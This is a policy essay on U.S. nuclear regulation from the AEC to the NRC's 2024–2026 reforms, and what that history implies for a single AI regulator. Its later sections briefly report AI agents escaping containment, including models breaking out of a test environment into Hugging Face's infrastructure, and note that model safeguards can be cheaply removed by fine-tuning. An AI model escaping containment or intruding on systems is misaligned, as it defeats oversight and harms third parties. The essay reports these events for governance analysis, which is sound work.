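One licensed power reactor partly melted down under the AEC (Fermi 1) and one under the NRC (Three Mile Island 2), and none has since. Two accidents are too few to compare the agencies by counting them. The NRC has overseen many more reactors for much longer, which is modest evidence in its favour, but designs and operators improved over the same period.

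Separation did not do much for public trust either. In one poll after Three Mile Island, opponents of new reactors outnumbered supporters for the first time. The NRC had been more candid than the AEC in at least one case. In 1972 the AEC had asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the odds of a severe accident. In the final report of October 1975, he concluded that nuclear risks were very small compared with those of fires, plane crashes and hurricanes. Critics said that his data did not support the report's summary, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary. The AEC, by contrast, had withheld its own alarming accident estimates from the 1960s. But the NRC acted more than three years after the report came out, and only two months before the accident.

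### What the Three Mile Island inquiry found

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission, chaired by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. The commission quoted an NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". It concluded that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given safety primary consideration. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history of NRC reform, quotes the commission's finding that "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" survived in key offices below the top.

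Several of the detailed findings fit that description. When a safety problem affected many plants, the NRC labelled it "generic" and could then license each plant without solving it. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended studying more kinds of accident, including unlikely ones, before the second Three Mile Island reactor went into commercial operation. The NRC's staff called this a generic issue, and the NRC gave the reactor its operating licence in 1978 without resolving it. As early as 1975, the NRC considered requiring better instruments for diagnosing accidents, but it delayed after the industry objected. Because the two-step licence had survived the breakup, companies still committed hundreds of millions of dollars before the full safety review.

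Other findings point to poor management. In September 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant, interrupted emergency cooling during a malfunction similar to the later one at Three Mile Island. An NRC inspector noticed the danger in 1978 and spent about five months trying to get someone in his office to act. He finally met with two of the commissioners a week before the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC had described the Ohio incident to other plants as a "valve malfunction" without mentioning what the operators did. An agency with no interest in promoting nuclear power could have made the same mistakes.

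"Promotional philosophy" may also be the wrong name for what Kemeny's commission saw. The staff who moved to the NRC came mostly from the AEC's regulatory side and had not run its reactor programme. For twenty years their main job had been to process applications. Officials who measure their work by licences issued can neglect the plants already running, even if they care little whether the industry grows. In GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), Congress's auditors reviewed eight investigations of the accident and reported that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important. Either a promotional outlook or a focus on licensing could explain that.

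Kemeny's commission concluded that the NRC, with its existing "organization, staff, and attitudes", could not provide an acceptable level of safety. Congress had removed the legal conflict of interest more than four years earlier, so the change of mandate had not been enough. The accident at Three Mile Island had a much larger effect. The NRC tightened operators' training and licensing, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, and set up an office to study operating problems. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. Separation may have made these changes easier, because the commissioners no longer had a reactor development programme to defend.

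### The charge that the NRC is too cautious

Critics of the NRC, including some commentators on AI, make the opposite complaint, that an agency responsible only for safety has no reason to care whether anyone builds a reactor. The public will blame it for a meltdown, but hardly anyone will blame it for pollution from a coal plant that kept running because a reactor never opened.

Jack Devanney, an engineer who has worked on reactor designs at the company ThorCon, makes the purest version of this argument. He would rather let the market balance safety against cost, with a well-defined scheme for compensating anyone harmed. But if a government agency has to do it, he wants that agency to be responsible both for providing nuclear power and for deciding how safe is safe enough. He thinks that a safety-only regulator with the final say means "guaranteed stagnation". He once asked some Indonesian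 regulators to weigh the hazards of nuclear power against those of coal, and one replied that coal was not his concern.

Devanney's evidence comes from the United States, France and Japan. He says the AEC's plants of the late 1960s produced some of the cheapest electricity ever and harmed no member of the public. In France in the 1970s, the safety regulator was an office inside the industry ministry, and the state utility in effect set its own standards. France did not have a fully independent regulator until 2006. By Devanney's account, France had nearly finished replacing fossil fuels in its power supply by then, so an independent regulator cannot explain why it began building fewer reactors. The French example does show that a country can build a large fleet of reactors without separating promotion from regulation.

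President Donald Trump made a similar charge in his executive order of May 23, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). He complained that instead of "efficiently promoting safe, abundant nuclear energy", the NRC had tried to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without proper regard for the cost. He also objected to the NRC's hourly fees for applicants, which he said reward slow reviews. As his main evidence, he said that between 1954 and 1978 the government authorised the construction of 133 reactors that companies later finished, but that only two of those the NRC had authorised since then had entered commercial operation.

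Devanney and Trump are right about the incentive, but a safety mandate does not stop an agency from considering cost. In 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, told a congressional committee that he had not imposed stricter emergency plans on existing plants because the agency had to balance costs against safety. The committee found that the plans would not have cost much. Since the 1980s, an NRC rule has also usually required the agency to justify the cost of a new requirement for an existing plant, unless the plant needs it for adequate protection. "Adequate protection" is itself a compromise, since Congress could have demanded the least possible risk.

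Congress can also push a cautious agency to be less cautious. Several utilities paid the consultants Towers Perrin to study the NRC in 1994, and 41 per cent of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution for not doing what the NRC asked. But three years later Congress's auditors criticised the NRC for tolerating declining performance at some plants. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the agency's budget by a third unless it concentrated on the most serious risks. Two years later the NRC replaced its inspection programme with one that graded problems by their importance to safety. The industry liked the new programme, and so did a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had been one of the AEC's main critics. The reform is some evidence that a safety-only agency can make sounder decisions without a duty to promote the industry, although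 the NRC made the change only under threat of a budget cut.

### Reactor orders and costs before and after 1975

Most of the trouble that stopped the growth of nuclear power started before the NRC took over regulation in January 1975, which suggests that the NRC's mandate was not the main cause. Longstreth and colleagues report that the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, when the AEC was still both promoter and regulator. The AEC's licensing and inspection work had grown sixfold in the 1960s, while its staff had grown by only half. Opponents seriously contested one licence in 1966 and nine in 1970.

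Utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973, more than in any other year, but only four in 1975. They placed their last orders of the century in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island. They eventually cancelled more than a hundred reactors, including every one ordered after 1973. The NRC had barely opened when orders collapsed. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made it very expensive to borrow for a plant that would earn nothing for years.

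Costs were also rising before the NRC existed. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff calculated in 1981 that reactors finished in 1978 cost more than twice as much per unit of capacity, after inflation, as those finished in 1971. The AEC had approved construction of all these plants, though the NRC supervised the last years of work on many of them. Longstreth and colleagues blame both the market and the regulators, whose new safety rules sometimes applied to plants already under construction.

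The better evidence against the NRC comes from the 1980s. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor got its construction permit in June 1970 and its operating licence six years later. The second got its permit in May 1974 and its operating licence in August 1987. The AEC issued both permits, but the second reactor spent most of those thirteen years under the NRC. Some of the delay probably came from rules that the NRC wrote in response to the accident at Three Mile Island, rather than to the change of mandate four years earlier. An agency that also promoted nuclear power would have had good reason to tighten its rules after a meltdown.

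Trump's count of reactors also leaves out those that the NRC approved but companies did not finish. Ponangi and Lutz (2025) report in *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* that the NRC has issued fourteen combined licences, which allow a company both to build and to operate a reactor. Companies have completed only two of those reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia. Cheap natural gas and weak demand ended most of the other projects. The NRC did make Vogtle harder to build by requiring the builders to take each of 180 design changes through its amendment process during construction. It had introduced the combined licence partly to spare companies the risk of needing a separate operating licence after they had started building.

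So the safety-only mandate did not cause the collapse in orders, but it may have made the NRC slower to relax rules that were no longer worth their cost. The dates of orders and cancellations cannot show whether it did.

### Carrigan's comparison of federal regulators

One agency's history is a weak test of a general claim about dual mandates. In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar at George Washington University, compared many agencies, separating regulators that also did other kinds of work from those that only regulated. He used scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, a questionnaire the White House budget office used between 2002 and 2008 to grade federal programmes on their purpose, planning, management and results. He controlled statistically for other differences between agencies.

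The regulators with several jobs scored worse on average, which gives limited support to the case for separation. The scores were budget officials' judgements of how well programmes met their goals, and did not measure accidents or the quality of particular safety decisions. Congress may also give several jobs to agencies whose work is difficult anyway, in which case splitting them would not raise their scores much.

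Carrigan also studied the Minerals Management Service, the offshore drilling regulator that Congress and the press blamed for the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. He found that its revenue collectors and safety regulators had worked largely apart, so combining their jobs in one agency was a poor explanation for the disaster. He put more weight on politicians' and the public's desire for domestic oil. Carrigan does not conclude that governments should always split such agencies, because jobs that depend on each other may need close coordination. The NRC, for example, depends on outside laboratories.

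### Offshore drilling, aviation and Japan

The Minerals Management Service leased parts of the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and regulated their safety. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven people and started an oil spill. Within a month the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the agency split into three parts, for revenue, leasing and safety, a process that took until October 2011. The split gave the safety staff their own agency, as the NRC's staff had gained in 1975. But in 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that the new safety bureau had still not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

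Congress changed less at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and aircraft and runs air traffic control. By law, the FAA had to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing 110 people, Congress rewrote the agency's duties to make safety the highest priority. But the legislators who settled the final text said they wanted to address the public's perception of a conflict between the two duties, not to change the FAA's organisation or work. The law still lists encouraging civil aeronautics among the things the FAA must consider.

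After Congress removed promotion from the FAA's mandate in 1996, the agency continued to let aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators criticised how much of that aircraft's review the FAA had left to Boeing. Removing promotion from a regulator's mandate does not give it more engineers, and a regulator with too few engineers has to rely on the company it regulates. American airlines had very few fatal crashes in the years after 1996, but this is hard to attribute to the change in the law because the airlines and the FAA also made many other improvements.

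Japan is the strongest evidence against Devanney's argument. Before 2011 its nuclear regulator belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was also responsible for the country's energy supply. Devanney praises the results, which he says were some sixty reactors built in an average of less than four years each. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could exceed fifteen metres, far above the plant's defences, but the regulator had not made the owner build better ones. An inquiry set up by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the company.

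In 2012 Japan created an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority and attached it to the environment ministry. Reactors have been slow to restart since. According to Devanney, when a prime minister called for faster restarts, the head of the authority replied that debates over whether to use nuclear power should not influence a regulator. In 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. Such caution has a drawback, since Japan burned more imported gas and coal while its reactors stood idle. But the Fukushima accident turned the Japanese public against nuclear power, and it happened under the kind of regulator that Devanney recommends.

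### How the two roles came partly back together, 2024–2026

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with large majorities from both parties. The act directed the NRC to regulate efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025 the NRC changed its mission statement to say that it protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. Avoiding unnecessary limits is different from promoting the industry, and the act did not give the NRC the AEC's old duty to encourage people to build reactors.

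Trump's May 2025 order went further. It stated that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", and presented this as what Congress had directed, though Congress had used milder words. The president also set a national goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050 and told the NRC to use that goal to guide a wholesale revision of its rules. The NRC had to finish the revision by November 23, 2026. Applicants for new reactors of any type would get a final decision within eighteen months of applying.

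The Department of Energy's approvals are a bigger step back towards the AEC. In another order of May 2025, Trump told the department to approve at least three new test reactors, with the goal that each would start a chain reaction by July 4, 2026. These reactors would not need NRC licences. That August the department chose eleven projects from ten companies. Deployable Energy's Unity became the third reactor to meet the deadline, the Department of Energy (2026) announced. Aalo-X became the fourth early on July 4, according to the Department of Energy (2026). It ran at "zero power", producing almost no heat. World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026) reported that Oklo became the fifth company to succeed when it started a reactor near Lockhart, Texas, in August 2026.

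The same department therefore chose the companies, had a presidential deadline to meet and decided whether the reactors were safe. Lewis Strauss was in a similar position in 1956, when he announced a date for the Fermi 1 groundbreaking before the AEC had finished its review. The danger is much smaller this time because a test reactor running at very low power produces little of the radioactive material that a power station holds. But the companies hope to sell these designs, and the department's judgement of a test reactor can now help them get a commercial licence.

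In its order, the White House wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to accept what the Department of Energy had already settled and look only at new risks. The NRC's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, a final rule of October 2026, lets an applicant cite an earlier approval by the department or the military as evidence that a reactor's safety features work. The applicant must show how that approval satisfies the NRC's requirements and address any differences in design, site or hazards. The NRC will still evaluate each commercial project independently, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). If its reviewers do that thoroughly, the rule mostly saves them from repeating tests, but reviewers who are short of time may rely on the judgement of the Department of Energy, which promotes the reactors.

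| Task | Under the 1974 law | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Considering the benefits of nuclear power | Mainly Congress and the Energy Research and Development Administration | The NRC must consider them too |
| Approving companies' new test reactors | Usually the NRC | The Department of Energy, for those in its pilot programme |
| Reviewing a design that the government has tested | The NRC judged it for itself | The NRC decides, but the company can cite the earlier approval |
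| Advice from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | On every reactor application | Mainly on new designs and important safety questions |

The NRC announced the change to the advisory committee's work in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), and the committee's chairman supported it. There is a good case for the change, because the committee would still review unfamiliar designs like Fermi 1. Longstreth and colleagues, who are wary of sweeping reform, also want it to stop reviewing routine applications. Newsroom America also reported that the NRC finished a rule in October to settle most contested hearings in about a year.

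Radiation limits have caused more disagreement. Gofman and Tamplin's 1969 estimates assumed that even the smallest dose does some harm. Trump had called that assumption unscientific, and in January 2026 the Department of Energy dropped it from its own rules. In July the NRC proposed to keep the assumption but to stop requiring companies to reduce doses as far below the legal limits as they reasonably can. This suggests that the NRC can still disagree with both the president and the department.

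How long it can do so is less certain, because the president now has more control over the agency. In 2025 Trump fired one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, despite the 1974 law's limits on removing them. Another order requires the NRC to send its draft rules to the White House for review, and Longstreth and colleagues say that the NRC can no longer show early drafts to the public. Congress tried in 1974 to protect the regulators from the agency that built reactors, but a president who wants more reactors can put the same pressure on them from outside. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, rejects the idea that the agency has lost its independence. Acharya's *'Independence does not mean isolation'* (2026) reports Nieh's view that regulators must license reactors faster because demand for power is rising.

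It is too early to know how the changes have affected safety. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a September 18 letter in which two senior Democrats, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, counted 47 regulations and 27 separate rulemakings under revision. They asked the NRC how it would notice if safety got worse, and what would make it restore a rule it had dropped. Newsroom America's list of NRC announcements shows that the broadest changes to licensing were still proposals that month.

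Licensing has become faster. The NRC finished its technical review of TerraPower's reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, in eighteen months, nine months ahead of schedule. According to *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump*, by August (2026), the NRC issued a construction permit on November 9, 2026, for four reactors at a Dow chemical plant in Texas, the third advanced project it had cleared that year. Dow said the same day that it had not yet decided whether to build the reactors.

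## Whether the AEC's history counts against a single AI agency

People who write about AI policy cite the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both for and against putting one agency in charge of AI. The argument against has five steps:

1. The AEC covered a whole technology.
2. It regulated that technology badly.
3. It regulated badly because it covered so much.
4. An AI agency would resemble the AEC in the ways that mattered.
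5. So Congress should not create one.

The history supports the conclusion only if the first four statements are all true. Even then, the conclusion depends on what the country would have instead.

### Three lessons from the same history

The Spectator's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) argues against a single AI agency by comparing AI to electricity. It imagines a government that set up a Department of Electricity in 1900 to write one code for everything with a battery, a motor or wiring, from houses and aeroplanes to toys and toasters, and calls that job hopelessly complex. Governments instead put electrical rules into building codes and product safety laws, which in the essay's view worked better than either a single code or no rules. The essay calls the AEC the real equivalent of that department. It adds that many energy analysts blame the slow licensing of reactors on the concentration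 of authority in the AEC and then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

The author does not want governments to leave AI alone. He or she also criticises Congress for shielding online businesses from some state and local taxes in 1998, and asks governments to update their existing rules for factories, warehouses and delivery vehicles. Fourteen months after the essay appeared, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, a counterpart to the essay's imaginary department, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

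Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, draw nearly the opposite lesson. In The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), they praise the 1954 Atomic Energy Act for letting private companies into the field under one federal regulator. They credit this framework with keeping America ahead in civilian and military nuclear technology for generations, and doing so safely. Because America again faces a great-power rival, they want "a centralized, clear regulatory environment" for AI that encourages commercial development.

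They have a point about clarity, since a utility in 1960 knew which agency to ask for a reactor licence. But the encouragement they admire was half of the AEC's dual mandate, and it led to the trouble over Fermi 1. In 1974, only twenty years into the period they praise (1954 to the present), Congress took promotion away from the regulator but left authority over reactors with the federal government. Any credit the framework deserves for the whole period therefore belongs to central authority, not to combining promotion with regulation.

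The United States did not always lead in atomic technology under central control, either. In *Who should hold the keys?*, Berger (2026) describes a conversation with the film-maker Marshall Herskovitz, who offered the stricter 1946 law as a model for AI, arguing that the United States had led the world even though private companies worked under federal control. Berger replies that the Soviet Union in 1954 and Britain in 1956 started atomic power plants before the Americans did. This is only weak evidence against central control, because the AEC was putting most of its effort into weapons.

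In June 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an independent body like the NRC to oversee AI. Blake Scholl, who runs the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, objected. In September Khanna (2026) asked for a federal agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes". The Federal Aviation Administration, however, must still consider how to encourage aviation, while the NRC has no general duty to promote reactors. By late September, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), Khanna was planning a bill for an agency that would license frontier models and regulate the chips they run on.

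Jack Devanney and President Trump complain that the NRC is too cautious, which is a common objection to using it as a model. That objection is about the agency's functions, and Devanney's remedy would bring back the AEC's dual mandate. People who cite the NRC's caution are therefore asking for the opposite reform from those who cite the AEC's leniency, even if both say nuclear history is a warning about AI.

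The NRC, Khanna's model, has also changed since Congress designed it. Three serving officials told E&E News that the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the Department of Energy or the White House (*How the NRC lost its independence*). The president has told it to consult the Defense and Energy Departments about radiation limits, according to the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence*.

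Congress may not be able to give a new agency the independence that the NRC once had. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) calls for a five-member commission for AI. He thinks there is a good argument for making it independent, but doubts that Congress still has the constitutional power to do so after recent Supreme Court decisions. He suggests that a president could publicly promise not to remove commissioners without cause, though he admits that nobody could enforce the promise. If he is right, even a regulator with no duty to promote AI could answer to a president who wants to promote it.

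### Whether the AEC covered a whole technology

The AEC covered most of nuclear technology, but its authority had gaps beyond radium, X-ray machines and the warming of river water. Its general radiation rules, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited, applied only to activities under an AEC licence, so they did not bind the weapons plants, which needed no licence.

The deadliest gap in the AEC's authority was in the uranium mines. The AEC bought uranium for its weapons programme, but its licensing power covered the ore only after it had left the ground. Uranium ore gives off radon, a radioactive gas that decays into solid particles, and miners breathed in both. For some time researchers could not explain the miners' lung cancers from the gas alone. When they included the particles, the calculated dose to the lung rose 76-fold, enough to explain the cancers, according to the Department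 of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments*.

According to the same account, the AEC was unwilling to press for safe radon limits or an effective ventilation programme, and the states' response was mostly unsatisfactory. Years of "intergovernmental buck passing" followed, and hundreds of miners died early. The AEC's interest as a buyer may have contributed, because better ventilation would have made the ore more expensive. But the gap in its authority also let it treat the miners as somebody else's responsibility.

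Uranium mills created a similar problem. They crushed the ore, extracted the uranium and piled up the rest, which was still radioactive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at first had authority over the uranium a mill produced but no direct authority over this waste. It could make a company stabilise the pile before ending its licence, but could not control the pile afterwards. In 1978 Congress fixed this by adding the waste to the materials the NRC could license.

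For this argument, it is therefore accurate enough to say that the AEC had authority over a whole technology. But the problems at the uranium mines and mills are evidence against blaming the breadth of that authority, because they arose partly where it was too narrow.

### Whether it regulated badly

The AEC has been criticized for nearly opposite reasons. Its critics in the 1960s and 1970s thought it approved reactors too easily, while The Spectator complains that the AEC and the NRC held reactors back.

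The Spectator's complaint fits the AEC poorly. The essay mentions that nuclear plants supply about a fifth of the country's electricity. Utilities ordered all of those plants while the AEC was in charge, except for the two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia. Construction permits did take much longer to get by 1970, but an agency that licensed only power reactors would have faced the same number of applications.

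The charge that the AEC was lenient has better evidence: the Fermi 1 permit, the cuts to emergency cooling research and the narrow reading of environmental law that the court rejected in the Calvert Cliffs case. But later tests mostly supported the AEC's 1973 limits for fuel cladding, and most reactors released far less radioactivity than the agency allowed. Its worst failures were in how it gathered, shared and used evidence, and good technical limits do not excuse them. Another agency with the same staff could have set equally good limits and been more honest about what it did not know.

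### Whether breadth was the cause

We can test the claim about breadth by changing one feature of the AEC at a time. The first imaginary agency in the table covers only power reactors but still funds, promotes and regulates them. The second covers everything the AEC covered but only regulates it. The entries are judgements about what would probably have happened.

| What went wrong | Reactors only, same functions | AEC's full scope, regulation only |
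|---|---|---|
| Commissioners approved Fermi 1 with safety questions still open | The same pressure to approve it | Less pressure |
| Emergency cooling research lost money to the breeder reactor | The same temptation | Less, if the agency controlled its own research |
| Weapons and naval divisions opposed lower radiation limits in 1969 | Avoided, because it would have had no such divisions | Avoided, for the same reason |
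| Protection against theft of nuclear materials got too little attention | Perhaps better, with fewer subjects to cover | The same problem |
| Nobody made the uranium mines safe | The same gap | The same gap, unless the law covered mines |

In the Fermi 1 and emergency cooling cases, narrowing the agency's scope would have changed little, because an agency that handled only reactors and promoted its own projects would have had the same reasons to hurry. Removing its job of promoting nuclear power would have helped more. The neglect of nuclear materials does show a drawback of a broad scope. Even officials who only regulate have limited time, and a dramatic hazard like a meltdown can take their attention away from a less visible one like theft.

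The AEC's breadth also made it more dangerous for the agency to both promote and regulate nuclear technology. It employed or funded so many experts on reactors and radiation that its critics could hardly find independent ones. An agency that funded and promoted only ships' reactors would have left plenty of experts free to criticise it. A dual mandate is therefore arguably worse in a broad agency than in a narrow one. That is a reason to be stricter about which functions a broad agency combines, but it does not show that breadth does harm by itself.

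An agency's authority can also be broad without being exclusive. Minnesota lost its case over stricter radiation limits because the courts found the AEC's authority exclusive. Congress could have given the AEC the same scope and let states add their own rules. If an AI agency had broad authority but other regulators kept theirs, a mistake by the agency would not automatically become the rule for everyone.

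The record after 1975 offers a rough check on whether the breadth of the AEC's authority made it lenient. The NRC took over the AEC's authority over civilian reactors and materials, but not its duty to promote them. If breadth were the cause, the NRC should have been lenient too. For a few years it arguably was, as the inquiry into Three Mile Island found, but in the decades since, many of its critics have called it too cautious. Meanwhile, the government went on regulating its own weapons plants, where serious problems continued. Both facts are better explained by the conflict between regulating a technology and promoting or running it than by the breadth of an agency's authority, although the accident at Three Mile Island and changes in the industry also affected the NRC.

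This evidence all comes from one agency. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on AI, and reports that some of their authors worry that a single case has no comparison group. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because it can show what not to do. That seems right for the dual mandate, because documents such as Commissioner Vance's explanation of his Fermi 1 vote record how it worked. But nobody has found a comparable statement that the AEC approved a reactor because it was also responsible for hospital isotopes.

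### Government monopoly and private developers

The most obvious difference between an AI agency and the AEC would be ownership. In 1947 the government owned nearly everything important in nuclear technology, whereas private companies build frontier AI. Companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024).

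An AI agency would have no equivalent of Hanford to clean up and no breeder reactor of its own to defend, so it could avoid the AEC's most serious conflicts of interest. This weakens the case against creating one. However, the AEC also owned laboratories full of people who understood reactors. A new AI agency would have to learn much of what it knew from the companies it regulated, which could make it slow, easy to mislead or both.

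The difference could also disappear if the government took over AI companies. Quartz reported in June 2026 that the ideas under discussion in Washington ranged from voluntary cooperation to nationalisation. An agency that ran these companies and also judged the safety of their models would closely resemble the AEC of 1947, and the AEC's history would count strongly against it.

Private ownership also lets very few people decide whether to release a model. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) compares the heads of frontier AI companies with an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. The comparison is loose, as Gibbons acknowledges, because a released model does harm only later, when someone misuses it. The head of a utility is a closer comparison, but he needed an operating licence from the AEC before loading fuel into a reactor. The lack of a similar requirement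 for AI companies strengthens the case for some outside check on releases, but several agencies could provide that check as effectively as one.

### Scarce materials and copyable software

Klyman and Piliero find one useful similarity between nuclear weapons and AI, in that both need scarce physical inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced AI model needs large numbers of specialised chips. When Klyman and Piliero wrote, the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for building such models. A regulator can count chips and track who has them, much as the AEC tracked fissile material.

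The likeness ends once a company has trained a model. Anyone can copy an openly released model, which is impossible with plutonium. Klyman and Piliero point out that people can also cheaply remove such a model's safeguards with some further training. Even the chips are harder to police than uranium, according to works that Hatz reviewed, because they give off no radiation that detectors could pick up.

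An AI agency would therefore have less control over its technology than the AEC had. That is a good reason to doubt promises that it could prevent all misuse, but not a reason to prefer several agencies, since they could not stop models being copied either. If nobody can recall a model after its release, the most important checks come before that, when a company buys chips, trains the model and tests it. A gap in oversight at any of those stages could do permanent harm, which is a reason to give one body authority over all of them.

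The boundary of an AI agency's authority would also be harder to draw. Uranium enriched to a given level is just as dangerous from year to year, but as dangerous AI models take less computing power to train, a limit based on that power would miss more of them. Officials might then be like the 1950s inspector who could control a hospital's cobalt but not its equally dangerous radium. The 1946 Act suggests a partial solution, because it let the AEC add new materials to its list of fissionable ones. Congress could let an AI agency update its definition of what it regulates in the same way, with some limit to keep it from claiming authority over all software.

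### Reactor designs and general-purpose models

A power reactor makes heat at one site for one main purpose, while a frontier model might draft letters, write software and answer chemistry questions. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has clear lines between peaceful and military use, such as enriching uranium to bomb grade, and that AI has none. For example, an AI system that helps scientists find a new drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

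The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich thinks this makes the nuclear lines look clearer than they were. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line was. Governments drew it through years of political, legal and technical negotiation, and they adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. So the lack of an obvious line in AI today does not prove that officials can never draw one.

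Breadth is still a strong argument against an agency for all uses of AI. No single staff could know enough about medicine, banking, schools and trucking to write good rules for each, and existing regulators already know those fields. The Spectator is right about this, and its imaginary department is a fair comparison for such an agency.

Electricity is a poor comparison for AI if the agency would cover only frontier models. Electricity is much the same from one power station to another, so the danger depends mostly on the wiring and the appliance. AI models differ a great deal in what they can do and how reliably they refuse to do harm, even when people use them for the same task. A dangerous fault in a widely used model may appear in hospitals, banks and factories at once, and their separate regulators cannot repair it. AI's generality therefore supports leaving its uses to existing regulators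 and making one body responsible for the models.

### Known and unknown accidents

By the late 1960s the AEC's engineers agreed that the accident they feared most was the loss of a reactor's cooling water. They could set numerical limits to guard against it, such as a maximum temperature for fuel cladding. Frontier AI has few such limits. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) explain in *When code isn't law* that a model's behaviour emerges from training instead of following a design, so nobody can check the model against a rule by inspecting it directly.

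Developers are still finding out how their systems fail. In the weeks before late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI (2026), a research institute for law and AI. The AI Security Institute is a government body, so its failure shows that a public agency can create the hazards it is supposed to study. If that agency also judged the safety of its own tests, it would have a smaller version of the problem the AEC had with its weapons plants.

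AI does differ from nuclear power, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Regulators had been preparing for a broken pipe, but the Three Mile Island accident began with a stuck valve and confused operators. Röhrlich also notes that nuclear energy's future looked as uncertain to the people who first tried to control it as AI's does to policymakers now.

Uncertainty about accidents is a reason not to fix detailed technical limits in law at the start, whoever writes them. A single regulator could impose the same wrong limit on every developer, whereas several regulators might try different limits and learn from the results. But uncertainty also makes each accident more valuable as evidence, and an agency that received reports from every developer could notice a pattern that no single company would see.

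### Risks that cross the boundaries between uses

That ability to see across companies and uses is the best argument for broad scope. Judge and colleagues think that oversight by an expert agency worked in aviation and nuclear power, and conclude that AI will probably need "consolidated authority", licensing and the power to intervene quickly. Several of the papers Hatz reviewed also call for a single outside body with clear responsibility for audits or incident response. Judge and colleagues' nuclear example deserves some caution, though, because Congress first gave this authority to the AEC, which also had to promote the industry.

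A recent case shows what a regulator organised by use might miss. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were still being tested, so no hospital, bank or factory was using them in a way that its own regulator would have examined. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office as well as the public, and that recent assessments suggested American state laws might be poorly equipped for such events. The argument for watching models across companies requires only that systems can do damage outside their test environment, so it would apply even if the Spectator article is right that fears of malevolent superintelligence are closer to science fiction than to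 science.

Rejecting a single agency would not necessarily leave AI to a set of expert regulators. In June 2026, officials were already exercising power over frontier AI as a whole, without an agency whose duties Congress had defined. The Trump administration used export controls that month to restrict access to a new AI model. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) records Representative Lori Trahan's complaint that appointees were deciding "company by company" who could use it, with no law or process. The president also asked companies that month to give the government 30 days to review models before release, but they were free to refuse.

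Broad scope gives an agency the chance to see a danger, but its staff still have to act on it. The NRC oversaw both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, but it did not pass on the main lesson of the Davis-Besse malfunction before the Three Mile Island accident. An AI agency could just as easily file away a report from one developer that another urgently needed.

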